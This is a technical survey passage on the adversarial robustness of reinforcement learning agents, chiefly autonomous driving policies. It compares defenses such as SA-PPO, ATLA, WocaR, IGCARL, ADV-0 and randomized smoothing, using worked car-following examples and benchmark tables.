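$$\sum_s \max\Big\{ \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \max_{a \neq a^*} Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*),\; -c \Big\}$$

The penalty stops falling once a* leads every other action by the margin c on all permitted observations.

The team compared the regularizer with plain adversarial training, in which the agent learns from attacked observations. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ordinary PPO scored 3,168 without an attack. Attacking half of the training steps reduced that score to 174, and attacking all of them reduced it to 6. A likely reason is that an agent attacked from the start never reaches the situations it needs to learn from. The set-up may also have contributed to the collapse, since the same team's later version of this baseline scored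 2,755 without an attack, though only 291 under attack.

The regularizer did much better. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged body, it raised PPO's score from 5,271 to 6,624 without an attack and from 884 to 6,074 under the strongest attack of the time. On Ant, a four-legged robot, SA-DDPG raised the score from 1,487 to 2,186 without an attack and from 142 to 2,007 under attack. The extra compute was modest for these robots because most of the training time goes into simulation. Training on Atari games took about 15 hours with DQN, 40 with SA-DQN and gradient search, and 50 with SA-DQN and convex relaxation.

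Convex relaxation can also prove that no permitted perturbation changes an action. It proved this for every action SA-DQN took in its test runs of Pong, but for only 47.5% of its actions in the game RoadRunner. The perturbation budget was one grey level, an eighth of the shuttle operator's.

### A gap of 20 meters read as 21

In an illustrative example, two cars drive at 15 m/s, and the rear car should keep a 20-meter gap. Its mean acceleration is k × (observed gap − 20) plus 0.6 times the difference between the two speeds, which it reads correctly. The acceleration noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². The ordinary policy has k = 0.5, and we assume the regularizer reduces this to 0.1. The attacker adds one meter to every gap reading.

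| | Ordinary policy | Regularized policy |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration at a gap of 20 m read as 21 m | 0.5 m/s² | 0.1 m/s² |
| SA-PPO penalty in this state | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Total variation distance | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| True gap after 2 seconds of false readings | 19.4 m | 19.9 m |
| True gap after 5 seconds | 18.8 m | 19.5 m |
| True gap in the long run | 19.0 m | 19.0 m |
| Smallest gap if the car ahead brakes at 2 m/s² for 2 seconds, no attack | 16.9 m | 15.3 m |

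The regularizer cuts the response to the false reading by a factor of 5 and the penalty by a factor of 25. But both cars end up 19 meters behind, because each keeps closing in until the false reading is 20 meters. The regularized car only takes longer to get there and avoids a small overshoot. It also reacts more slowly to real changes, so it comes 1.6 meters closer when the car ahead brakes (last row).

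The loss bound does not help in choosing between them, because it gives 7,582 R_max and 1,578 R_max, and the largest possible loss is 100 R_max. The bound would fall below that only if the policy changed its acceleration by less than about 0.006 m/s² per meter of gap, which would mean effectively ignoring the gap.

The regularizer is often less harmful than a linear policy suggests. A neural network's output can change sharply over a small range of inputs, with a reading of 20.0 meters giving no acceleration and one of 20.4 meters giving 2 m/s². Attackers look for these sharp changes, and removing them does not harm ordinary driving. However, the penalty measures only how much the action changes, so it also weakens responses that the task needs.

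### Training against a learned adversary

Smoothing the network cannot fix a policy whose plan is fragile. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with an agent that moves on a small grid toward a goal, past traps. Its policy was a table of the best action for each square, with no neural network, yet an attacker who could shift its observed position by one square repeatedly drove it into a trap.

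Once the attacker's policy is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, in which past observations help it infer the true state. In this small environment, a policy with eight memory states almost eliminated the effect of the attack.

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) applies both ideas to larger tasks. Since finding the worst attack on a fixed agent is an ordinary MDP, a second network can learn the attack by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the agent's reward as its own. The agent collects a batch of experience against the fixed adversary and updates, then the adversary does the same against the fixed agent. ATLA also gives the agent an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier observations. DARRL and IGCARL train driving agents against learned adversaries.

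The table gives average scores on four simulated robots, without an attack and under the strongest of six kinds of attack. The attack budgets apply to normalized sensor readings and range from 0.05 to 0.15. The figures date from 2021, and none of the tasks involves driving.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
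| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA, no memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| PPO with LSTM | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with LSTM and SA penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

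Memory alone gives little protection. The paper's text says that ATLA without memory outperforms SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but its table shows the opposite. ATLA with an LSTM beats SA-PPO on those two robots but loses to it on Ant and HalfCheetah. Combining all three parts gives the highest score under attack on every robot, although the lead over ATLA with an LSTM on Walker2d is only 20 points.

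SA-PPO is the clearest case of a defense that lowers the ordinary score. On HalfCheetah it lowered that score by 49%, compared with 13% for the combined method. On Hopper, the strongest penalty tested (the largest κ) reduced the ordinary score to 1,436, and the agent still did worse under attack than one trained with ATLA.

The comparison is unusually careful for its time. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents, reported the one with median robustness, and searched for the most damaging of 100 to 200 learned attackers. The learned attacks made the ordinary Ant and HalfCheetah agents run backward, which explains their negative scores, while the strongest earlier attack had only stopped them. ATLA needed 5 million simulation steps on three of the robots, compared with 2 million for PPO, and both needed 10 million on Ant. A learned adversary takes much more computation for agents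 that see images.

### Worst-case-aware training

WocaR, which Liang and colleagues published in 2022, avoids training an attacker. It works out which actions an attacker could trigger in each state within the budget, and learns the value of a run in which the worst of them happens every time:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{adv}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big]$$

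Here A_adv(s′) is the set of actions that the attacker can trigger in the next state. Training raises this worst-case value along with the ordinary one. The SA penalty counts every change of action equally, whereas the worst-case value falls only if the change reduces reward. For example, it stays the same if an attack makes the car choose a different but equally good lane, and falls a lot if the attack makes the car miss a braking maneuver.

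*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) tested WocaR and SA-DQN alongside its own methods. The table gives scores on two Atari games without an attack and under the worst of three attacks, with budgets of 1 and 15 grey levels. SA-DQN and WocaR were trained for a budget of 1 grey level. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. These figures are also historical, and each is an average of only ten games.

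| Method | Pong: none / 1 / 15 | Freeway: none / 1 / 15 | Training time, Pong | Decisions per second, Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21 / −21 / −21 | 34 / 0 / 0 | 18 hours | not reported |
| SA-DQN | 21 / 21 / −21 | 30 / 20.1 / 0 | 38 hours | 502 |
| WocaR | 21 / 21 / −21 | 31.2 / 24.9 / 21.6 | 50 hours | 635 |
| DP-DQN, full diffusion | 19.9 / 19.9 / 19.3 | 28.8 / 28.6 / 28.6 | 49.5 hours | 6.6 |
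| DP-DQN, fast diffusion | 20.8 / 18.6 / 18.2 | 31.2 / 30.0 / 28.9 | 43 hours | 93 |

WocaR's score of 21.6 on Freeway is weak evidence of robustness to large perturbations, because Sun and Zheng found that the agent moved forward whatever it saw. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, always moving forward earns about 21 points. The rule of continuing straight ahead did well on nuScenes for a similar reason.

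### Pessimism, beliefs and cleaned observations

Sun and Zheng point out that SA-DQN and WocaR choose actions from true states in training and from false ones in use. Their agent instead assumes that every observation may be false, in training as well, and picks the action whose worst case is best:

$$\pi(\tilde{s}) = \arg\max_a \min_{\bar{s} \in B(\tilde{s})} Q(\bar{s},a)$$

Here s̃ is the observation, and the minimum is over all true states that could have produced it. This can be too cautious, since the worst state considered may be 2ε away from the real one. The agent therefore maintains a belief set M of possible true states. After each action, it finds the states it could have reached from M and keeps only those within the perturbation budget of the new observation.

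In the car-following example, suppose the budget is one meter and an accurate reading of 20 meters is followed 0.1 seconds later by a false one of 21. After the first reading, the true gap must lie between 19 and 21 meters. At equal speeds it can change by perhaps 0.1 meters before the next reading, which widens the range to 18.9 to 21.1. The second reading implies a gap of 20 to 22 meters, so the true gap must be between 20 and 21.1. If a shorter gap is worse whatever the car does, the car drives as if the gap were 20 meters, which is correct. The drawback is that the car keeps extra distance in normal traffic, because with accurate readings it drives as if the gap were one meter shorter than it is. If the attacker subtracts a meter, the error can reach two meters.

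The protection depends on assuming the right attack budget. If the attacker can add three meters and the car allows for only one, the belief can exclude the true gap. Sun and Zheng also prove a bound on the loss, but it has the same weakness as the earlier bound, because at γ = 0.99 it has a multiplier of 19,900 and a further factor that grows with the number of states.

Exact beliefs take too much computation in large problems, so BP-DQN, the version for low-dimensional inputs, uses a recurrent network to generate 30 guesses at the true state. Sun and Zheng tested it on a 10 by 10 map where the agent has to find gold and avoid a bomb, and an attacker can shift each of the agent's observed coordinates by 0.5. Under a PGD attack, SA-DQN scored −100, pessimism alone scored −71, beliefs alone scored 46, and pessimism and beliefs together scored 176. BP-DQN took about nine hours to train, compared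 with three for SA-DQN.

For images, DP-DQN uses an input-transformation defense, which cleans the observation before the agent acts on it. It runs the perturbed frame through a diffusion model trained on clean frames, generates four cleaned versions, and applies the pessimistic rule to them. As the table shows, it held its score on both games under perturbations of 15 grey levels, although it was trained for only one grey level. The full version makes 6.6 decisions per second on 84 by 84 pixel frames with a high-end graphics card, so a car at 15 m/s would travel 2.3 meters between decisions. The faster version makes 93 per second but is somewhat less robust on Pong.

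Cleaning works on these images because pixel noise produces frames that the game could never show. But a false gap of 21 meters is a normal reading, so a diffusion model has no basis for correcting it. Sun and Zheng make the same point about coordinates on their map, where they rely on history instead.

Rounding is a transformation that takes less computation. If the car rounds every gap to the nearest 5 meters, a true gap of 20 meters that is read as 21 still becomes 20, and the attack has no effect. But a true gap of 22 meters that is read as 23 becomes 25 instead of 20, so a 1-meter error changes the rounded value by 5 meters. Rounding protects gaps near the middle of each rounding interval but makes the attack worse near the edges, and an attacker who knows the intervals can wait until the gap is near an edge.

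## Driving agents trained against a learned adversary

A driving agent earns reward for speed as well as safety, so the attack that reduces its reward the most does not always cause a crash. The results of adversarial training therefore depend heavily on the adversary's reward. They also depend on how far ahead the adversary plans, and on whether it falsifies the agent's observations, disturbs the agent's controls or drives another car.

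### Attackers that look one step ahead

Xiangkun He, Chen Lv and colleagues did much of the early work on driving agents that receive falsified observations. They trained one agent to change lanes and another to merge at highway on-ramps, and in 2024 they published DARRL (defense-aware robust reinforcement learning). Fan, Wei and colleagues use DARRL as their main point of comparison in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

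At each time step, DARRL's attacker searches for the observation error most likely to cause a collision. The search combines FGSM with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. The agent maximizes its reward under these errors while keeping a cost below a limit.

A Lagrange multiplier λ turns such a limit into a penalty. For a reward R, a cost C and a limit d, the agent maximizes R − λ(C − d), where λ grows while C is above d and shrinks while C is below it. The developer chooses the limit and training adjusts the penalty weight, whereas with SA-PPO the developer has to find a good weight κ by trial and error.

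An attacker that looks only one step ahead can miss attacks that build up slowly. Suppose a car approaches an intersection at 13 m/s, and false readings make it accelerate at 0.5 m/s² for three seconds. No single reading puts it in danger. But after three seconds the car is traveling at 14.5 m/s and is 2.25 meters farther along than it would have been. Braking at 7.6 m/s², it needs 13.8 meters to stop instead of 11.1, so the extra travel and longer stopping distance together take away about five meters of room.

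The on-ramp agent from He and colleagues faced an adversary that planned ahead, according to Fan and colleagues, but that adversary simply minimized the agent's reward.

### From a target action to a false observation

Fan and colleagues' IGCARL (Intelligent General-sum Constrained Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) uses a second reinforcement learning agent as the adversary, which receives a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. It learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that encourages exploration by also rewarding randomness in the actions. The adversary alters only what the driving agent observes, so the game follows the state-adversarial MDP.

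The attack has three steps:

1. The adversary reads the true observation o and picks a target acceleration, such as +4 m/s² when the agent ought to brake.
2. A gradient search looks for an error δ, with no entry larger than ε, that brings the agent's response as close as possible to the target. It minimizes ‖a_adv − π(o + δ)‖², where a_adv is the target and π is the agent's policy.
3. The agent receives o + δ and chooses its acceleration.

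The adversary therefore has to learn to choose only one number per time step, while the gradient search computes the error to add to each observed value. If the target is out of reach within the budget, the agent's response moves only part of the way toward it. The adversary can still learn, because its reward depends on collisions and not on reaching the target.

The gradient search is the Basic Iterative Method, a forerunner of PGD. It takes 50 steps of size ε/50, so an observed value reaches the edge of the budget only if all 50 steps push it in the same direction. Larger steps might find stronger attacks. The update formula in the paper adds the sign of the gradient, which would push the agent's response away from the target, so a reimplementation would need to subtract it.

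### Two constraints on the driving agent

The agent's reward at each step is its speed divided by the maximum speed, minus 1 if it collides. Learning from perturbed observations can worsen its ordinary driving, and IGCARL limits this with two constraints:

$$C_1 = \mathbb{E}\big[\min_i Q_i^{adv}(o, \pi(o))\big] \le d_1, \qquad C_2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\|\pi(o) - \pi(o')\|^2\big] \le d_2$$

Here o′ is the perturbed observation, and both limits are 0.01.

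C₁ constrains collision risk. Q^adv is the adversary's estimate of its own future reward, so it measures how likely a collision is after a given action. The constraint applies this estimate to the action the agent would take with a true observation. It uses the minimum of two separately trained estimates, as is common in SAC. The adversary learned Q^adv while attacking, so the estimate reflects risk under continued attack and is pessimistic for ordinary traffic. The limit of 0.01 is not exactly a 1% chance of collision, because SAC includes an entropy bonus in the same estimate.

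C₂, the policy-consistency constraint, keeps the agent's response to the perturbed observation close to its response to the true one. Fan and colleagues credit the idea to DARRL, and it closely resembles the SA penalty. The main difference is that the SA penalty uses the perturbation that changes the action most, while C₂ uses the one the adversary chooses in order to cause a crash.

Each constraint has its own multiplier, which gives the combined objective

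$$\min_{\lambda_1, \lambda_2 \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - \lambda_1 (C_1 - d_1) - \lambda_2 (C_2 - d_2)$$

Training alternates between two updates, a procedure known as primal-dual optimization. The first changes the policy to raise this objective with the multipliers fixed. The second changes each multiplier according to how far its constraint is from the limit:

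$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(C_k - d_k)\big)$$

The step size η is only 0.00005, so λ₂ may grow too slowly to enforce the limit on C₂. A training run has at most 3,000 episodes of 30 steps, or 90,000 steps. If λ₂ starts at zero and changes once per step, and C₂ stays at 0.05 (five times its limit), each update adds 0.000002 and λ₂ reaches only 0.18 by the end of training. The penalty would be much stronger if the code measured acceleration in m/s² instead of on a scale from −1 to 1, because the squared differences would be up to 58 times larger.

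Fan and colleagues illustrate each constraint with an example scene. In one, the agent without C₂ switches from braking to accelerating when the adversary perturbs its observation. With C₂, its braking changes only from 5 to 6 m/s². They report no success rates for IGCARL without the constraints, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

### Should the adversary want only crashes?

In a zero-sum game, the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. IGCARL uses a general-sum game, in which the two rewards need not be opposites. Fan and colleagues argue that a zero-sum adversary may focus on making the car slow or uncomfortable, since that also lowers the agent's reward.

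This could happen under IGCARL's reward function. An unattacked car that drives at 13 m/s, with a maximum of 15 m/s, for a full 30-step episode earns about 26 points. An attack that holds the car at 2 m/s leaves it with 4 points, while a crash that ends the episode at step 20 leaves it with about 16. A zero-sum adversary would therefore gain more by making the car crawl than by crashing it, and an agent trained against that adversary would see few of the attacks that matter most for safety.

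One advantage of the zero-sum game is that if the adversary is optimal, no other attacker with the same budget can push the agent's reward below its score against that adversary. An adversary trained only to cause collisions can give such a guarantee only for collisions. Its training objective doesn't cover an attacker who wants the car to stop in the middle of a junction, even if that attacker's perturbations are no larger.

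A developer could also keep the zero-sum game and raise the penalty for a collision, say from 1 to 50. The adversary would then favor causing crashes, and the score would still be a lower bound. But the agent would become more cautious, because the same reward trains both sides. Separate rewards let the developer make the adversary focus on crashes without changing how the agent trades speed against safety. Fan and colleagues did not train a zero-sum version of IGCARL, so their results do not show how much separate rewards help.

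### An unprotected left turn

Fan and colleagues tested IGCARL on unprotected left turns across oncoming traffic in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The agent observes its own speed and heading, and the relative distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles, about 20 numbers in all. It controls only acceleration, between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s². An episode succeeds if the car reaches its target lane without a collision.

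The table shows the success rate, in percent, over 200 test episodes and the average speed without an attack. SAC with a collision limit adds a Lagrange multiplier but trains on accurate observations. FNI, another method from He and colleagues, aims to make the agent avoid danger and also trains without an attacker.

| Method | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | Speed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
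| SAC | 100.0 | 99.2 | 35.4 | 6.5 | 13.11 m/s |
| SAC with collision limit | 100.0 | 98.5 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 13.12 m/s |
| FNI | 100.0 | 90.4 | 50.3 | 7.0 | 12.76 m/s |
| DARRL | 98.5 | 97.4 | 57.3 | 68.2 | 12.78 m/s |
| IGCARL | 100.0 | 96.0 | 74.5 | 87.2 | 12.57 m/s |

At the largest budget, IGCARL succeeds in 87.2% of episodes and DARRL in 68.2%, a difference of 19 percentage points. The lead is probably real, since chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 4 points with 200 episodes per method. Fan and colleagues write in their abstract that IGCARL improves the success rate by "at least 27.9%", which is the relative improvement at this budget. The claim does not hold at ε = 0.01, where plain SAC has the highest success rate and IGCARL trails DARRL slightly.

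The test also favors IGCARL, which trained against the same kind of adversary that the test uses, whereas DARRL trained against a one-step attacker. Both methods do better at 0.05 than at 0.03, which is a reason to question the strength of the attack.

The defense slightly reduces speed. Without an attack, IGCARL averages 12.57 m/s, 4.2% slower than the fastest method, although the paper's text gives the gap as 2.5%. This adds about a third of a second over 100 meters. IGCARL's success rate without an attack is 100%, but three other methods in the table match it, so this test is too easy to reveal a small loss of driving skill.

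Fan and colleagues also plotted how the agents behaved during one attacked episode. The four other methods in the table collided between roughly steps 15 and 20, after several steps of small changes in their actions. IGCARL's actions hardly changed during the first 14 steps. In a separate test with errors along the policy's gradient, TD3, another standard agent, changed its actions least among the methods other than IGCARL. Yet TD3 succeeded in only 5.3% of episodes at ε = 0.05. A policy can therefore look stable on individual observations and still fail when an adversary plans its attacks over time.

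In another test, which used two environments, IGCARL's success rate at ε = 0.05 was about 10 percentage points higher than DARRL's, but the traffic settings make this result hard to interpret. The probability that a vehicle arrives in any second is 0.5 in training, but 0.03 and 0.07 in the test environments. The training value may be a misprint for 0.05, which lies between the two test values. If 0.5 is correct, the test covers only traffic much lighter than in training.

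### The distance to a camera-based policy

These results are weak evidence about policies that drive from camera images. IGCARL, like the highway-env agents, gets its list of nearby vehicles from another system. The adversary can slightly change the measurements in that list but cannot add or remove vehicles. An attack on a camera could do both, and a detector that misses an oncoming truck makes a far larger error than any budget in the table allows.

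The budget of 0.05 applies to the observation vector, so its physical size depends on how the code scales each value. If the code divided distances by 50 meters, 0.05 would be 2.5 meters. A developer would need to measure the real detector's errors under attack and compare them with that figure.

The policy also controls only acceleration. The car follows a fixed path through the turn, so it cannot leave the road or drift into another lane, and a false heading can cause harm only by changing when the car speeds up or brakes. A policy that steers as well can fail in more ways.

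IGCARL could in principle train on images, since neither constraint depends on the type of input, but the main obstacle is computing time. Bouzidi and colleagues needed one to two seconds for 20 gradient steps against a camera-based planner. At that speed, 50 steps at each of 90,000 time steps would take 62 to 125 hours, excluding the training itself. Training would also need more time steps, because a policy needs far more experience to learn from images than from 20 numbers.

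### Disturbing the controls

An adversary can also interfere with the car's actions rather than its observations. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to keep or change lanes on a straight three-lane road with no other vehicles. The adversary added disturbances of up to 20% of the maximum steering and acceleration, or 4 degrees and 0.6 m/s². These represent wind, a worn steering system or an inaccurate model of the car.

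The team found three problems with a zero-sum adversary. Some agents became too cautious, and others failed so often early in training that they never recovered. The adversary also learned to apply the largest disturbance nearly all the time, so the agent adapted to that pattern and handled others poorly.

Their solution was to give the adversary a bonus for staying below the maximum disturbance. Early in training, weak disturbances are enough to disrupt the agent, so the adversary does best by using them and collecting the bonus. As the agent improves, the adversary gains more from stronger disturbances than it loses in bonus. The difficulty rises with the agent's skill, much as AutoJoin's ceiling on image corruptions rises as the steering loss falls.

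They also compared two ways of training the driving agent and its adversary. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), each side trains against the other's latest version. In neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), each side trains against the average of the other's past behavior, so its opponent changes more smoothly.

Only training with both NFSP and the bonus improved safety consistently. The resulting agent had no failures against a new adversary trained specifically to attack it. It was also safer when the simulated steering responded more slowly than in training or the distance between the axles changed, though its reward was slightly lower in both tests. The other robust methods generally drove less safely and less efficiently than the ordinary agent. Each test had 500 simulated runs, and a failure meant leaving the road, since there was nothing to hit. The study is mainly of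 historical interest now, but its problem with an overly strong adversary recurs in later work.

### Hostile traffic

ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, uses other drivers as the adversary. They cut in, brake suddenly or turn across the agent's path, while the agent's sensors work correctly. The experiments replay recorded traffic from Waymo's motion dataset in the MetaDrive simulator.

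A trajectory generator, pretrained on real traffic, proposes 32 possible paths for one nearby vehicle. Simulating the agent's response to every path would take too long, so the code compares each path with the agent's five most recent drives through the same scene. It checks for overlaps between the vehicles and estimates the agent's reward from its progress and any crash. It then chooses a path at random, giving more weight to those that leave the agent with less reward:

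$$P(k) = \frac{\exp(-\hat{J}_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-\hat{J}_j/\tau)}$$

Here Ĵ is the estimated reward for path k. At a low temperature τ the adversary almost always picks the worst path, while at a high one it picks nearly at random. The team found that 0.1 worked best and that values near zero let the adversary overwhelm the agent, as in the 2019 study. With τ = 0.1, a path that lowers the agent's reward by one more point is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen, which is nearly the same as always picking the worst. The code may therefore rescale the rewards first.

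The generator also learns during training. The code pairs up proposed paths and updates the generator to make the more harmful path in each pair more likely, a technique borrowed from training language models on human preferences. A penalty keeps the generator close to its pretrained version so that the vehicle still moves like real traffic.

Continuously updating the generator seems to matter. When agents trained with TD3 faced a generator that had learned only from the untrained agent and then stayed fixed, their crash rate was 37.8%, worse than the 34.4% of agents trained on recorded traffic alone. With continuous updates, it fell to 25.5%. Deng and colleagues' retrained steering networks had a weakness similar to that of the agents trained against the fixed generator.

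The main comparison covers six reinforcement learning algorithms with five random seeds each. The agents trained on 400 recorded scenes and were tested on 100 others. In the table, "hand-coded" means that a fixed rule steers the other vehicle into the agent's path. CAT, a method from 2023, picks the path most likely to cause a collision but never updates its generator. The last two columns use separate scenes that the team chose because they were rare or dangerous, and the traffic in them reacts to the car.

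| Trained with | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, ADV-0 adversary | Near misses, rare scenes | Time needing emergency braking, rare scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 89.5% | 69.7% |
| Hand-coded adversary | 20.1% | 33.1% | 74.5% | 48.8% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 83.0% | 44.8% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 63.5% | 33.7% |

ADV-0 improved ordinary driving as well as driving under attack. In recorded traffic, the average share of the route completed rose from 69% to 74%. A likely reason is that the adversary's maneuvers are real events in the simulation, so the agent learns responses that are also correct in ordinary traffic, such as leaving room for a car that cuts in, rather than mistakes such as braking for a false reading. The extra scenes also add variety to a training set of only 400 scenes, so the gain in ordinary traffic might shrink with more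 data.

The agents are still poor drivers, crashing in about one of every six ordinary scenes. The results for rare scenes do not include crash rates, which makes the near-miss figures incomplete. A near miss means coming within half a meter of another road user, or within one second of a collision, without colliding, so an agent could reduce its near misses by crashing more often. The drop in time needing emergency braking (more than 6 m/s²) is better evidence, because a crash would not hide it in the same way.

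The team also fine-tuned two planners that output a path. PlanTF scores several candidate paths, and SMART builds a path piece by piece. Averaged over the five test environments, PlanTF's crash rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3% and SMART's from 39.6% to 30.5%. In recorded traffic alone, each planner's crash rate fell by only about two percentage points. A penalty for deviating from 10 m/s grew by 18.5% for PlanTF and 8.3% for SMART, which the team attributes to more cautious speeds. However, PlanTF's planned paths covered 16% more distance in the same two seconds, so caution cannot fully explain the increase in its penalty.

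ADV-0's results conflict with IGCARL's case for a collision-only adversary. Agents trained against an ADV-0 generator that was rewarded only for collisions crashed in 27.0% of test scenes, compared with 24.0% when the generator used the full reward. The collision-only adversary caused few other failures, such as leaving the road, so the agents had less practice avoiding them. However, the 3-point gap is only slightly larger than the typical variation between random seeds, and ADV-0 and IGCARL attack different things. A developer who already penalizes crashes heavily in the agent's reward has less need for a separate adversary reward.

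The paper includes a theorem that an agent's reward in real traffic cannot fall below its reward under the adversary by more than a stated amount:

$$J_{real} \ge J_{adv} - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma V_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D_{KL}}$$

V_max is the largest possible value, and D_KL measures how far the generator has moved from its pretrained version. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 140 V_max. The team measured a divergence of 0.27 after two million training steps, which gives a bound of about 73 V_max on the loss, although no policy can lose more than 2 V_max. The bound is informative only when the divergence is below about 0.0002. It also assumes that the pretrained generator reproduces real traffic accurately.

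ADV-0's agents receive the car's own motion, route information and a simulated lidar scan with 30 beams, and no camera images. The team suggests that camera input may require a differentiable renderer, one through which gradients can pass. But ADV-0 never computes gradients through the simulator, so an ordinary renderer might be enough. Computation would be a bigger problem. With the current inputs, a million training steps took 5.9 hours on two graphics cards, compared with 4.0 for CAT.

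### Why these defenses do not replace one another

Hostile traffic changes how the driving scene develops, as in a robust MDP, while false observations change only what the agent sees. An agent facing hostile traffic needs larger safety margins and earlier braking, but one facing false observations needs a policy whose actions change little when its input changes slightly. ADV-0 leaves observation-based methods out of its comparison for this reason.

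Larger margins may still help a little against false observations. An agent that has learned to keep 25 meters behind another car, because drivers sometimes brake hard, still has 24 meters if an attacker makes the gap look one meter longer. But training on accurate observations does little to stop a neural network from reacting sharply to tiny changes in its input. In the left-turn test, SAC with a collision limit had learned to avoid crashes and succeeded in every episode without an attack, but in fewer than one in 20 at ε = 0.05.

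IGCARL's agents are robust to false readings, but they encountered only traffic that followed SUMO's standard driving model, so it is also unclear whether they could handle an aggressive driver.

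## Randomized smoothing of steering and trajectory outputs

An agent trained against one learned adversary may still fail against a stronger one. Randomized smoothing instead provides a certificate, a proven limit on how far the output can move under any perturbation of a given size. It works with any existing network and treats it as a black box. However, the limits are loose for camera images, and nearly all research on continuous outputs comes from outside driving.

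### Averaging over noisy copies

A smoothed steering policy works in three steps. It makes many copies of the camera image and adds fresh random noise to each one. It runs the steering network on every copy. Then it steers by the mean or the median of the results. For a network f and normally distributed noise G with standard deviation σ on every pixel value, the mean version is

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+G)\big], \qquad G \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

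If f outputs 0 degrees on one image and 10 degrees on an almost identical one, an attacker can exploit the jump with a tiny perturbation. The smoothed policy g averages f's outputs over noisy copies of each image. The noisy copies of the two images have nearly the same distribution, so their average outputs must be close, and g changes gradually from one image to the other.

Smoothing does not help a linear policy such as the one in the earlier example. The noise cancels in the average, so g equals f, and an attacker can shift both outputs by the same amount. Smoothing helps only where the output changes sharply over short distances.

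### How far the mean can move

The proof works by finding the worst network to smooth. It considers networks whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 and have mean p over the noisy copies of an image x. The attacker shifts x by δ, whose l2 norm is r, and the worst network is the one with the highest mean output over the noisy copies of the shifted image.

The worst network gives high outputs to images that are common in the second cloud and rare in the first, which are the images farthest in the direction of δ. It therefore outputs 1 beyond some plane perpendicular to δ and 0 before it. The noise along δ is normally distributed, so p determines the position of the plane. Moving the cloud a distance r closer to the plane raises the mean output from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

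Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, state this bound for outputs in any fixed range. For steering commands between −1 and 1 it becomes

$$2\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\tfrac{g(x)+1}{2}\big) - \tfrac{r}{\sigma}\Big) - 1 \;\le\; g(x+\delta) \;\le\; 2\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\tfrac{g(x)+1}{2}\big) + \tfrac{r}{\sigma}\Big) - 1$$

Suppose the car is driving straight ahead, so g(x) = 0, and take σ = 0.25 and r = 0.05 with pixel values from 0 to 1. Then r/σ = 0.2 and Φ(0.2) = 0.579, so the steering command can change by at most 2 × 0.579 − 1 = 0.16. If ±1 means ±25 degrees, the limit is 4 degrees.

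A steering certificate in degrees is hard to interpret unless it specifies whether the angle is that of the front wheels or the steering wheel. For the shuttle, a bound of 4 degrees is too large if it refers to the front wheels. With a 2.7-meter wheelbase, it gives a curvature of about 0.026 per meter, seven times the error that would take the shuttle one meter off center in three seconds. If the 25 degrees refer to the steering wheel, which typically turns about 15 times as far as the front wheels, the same bound is half the error the operator can tolerate.

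The bound is also pessimistic because it uses only the range and mean of the outputs. The network that reaches it steers fully left on half of the noisy copies of the input and fully right on the other half, so it would be unfit for use in a car.

### What an l2 radius covers

DAVE-2 takes images of 66 by 200 pixels with three channels, or 39,600 values. Changing every value by one grey level gives an l2 norm of √39,600/255 = 0.78, about 16 times the radius of 0.05 in the example. A perturbation within that radius can change one value by 12 grey levels, or 162 values (0.4% of the total) by one level each.

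At r = 0.78, the same bound allows the steering command to move by up to 24.95 of the 25 degrees. The shuttle operator's threat model allows every input value to change by up to 8 grey levels, which corresponds to a norm of 6.2. Limiting the movement to 4 degrees at that norm would require noise with a standard deviation 31 times the full range from black to white.

The operator would also have to consider driving performance when choosing σ. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels and hides faint lane markings. Increasing σ improves the certificates but degrades the images further. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several results suggesting that this tradeoff is inherent in smoothing. Larger images ease it somewhat, because a network can average the noise over more pixels.

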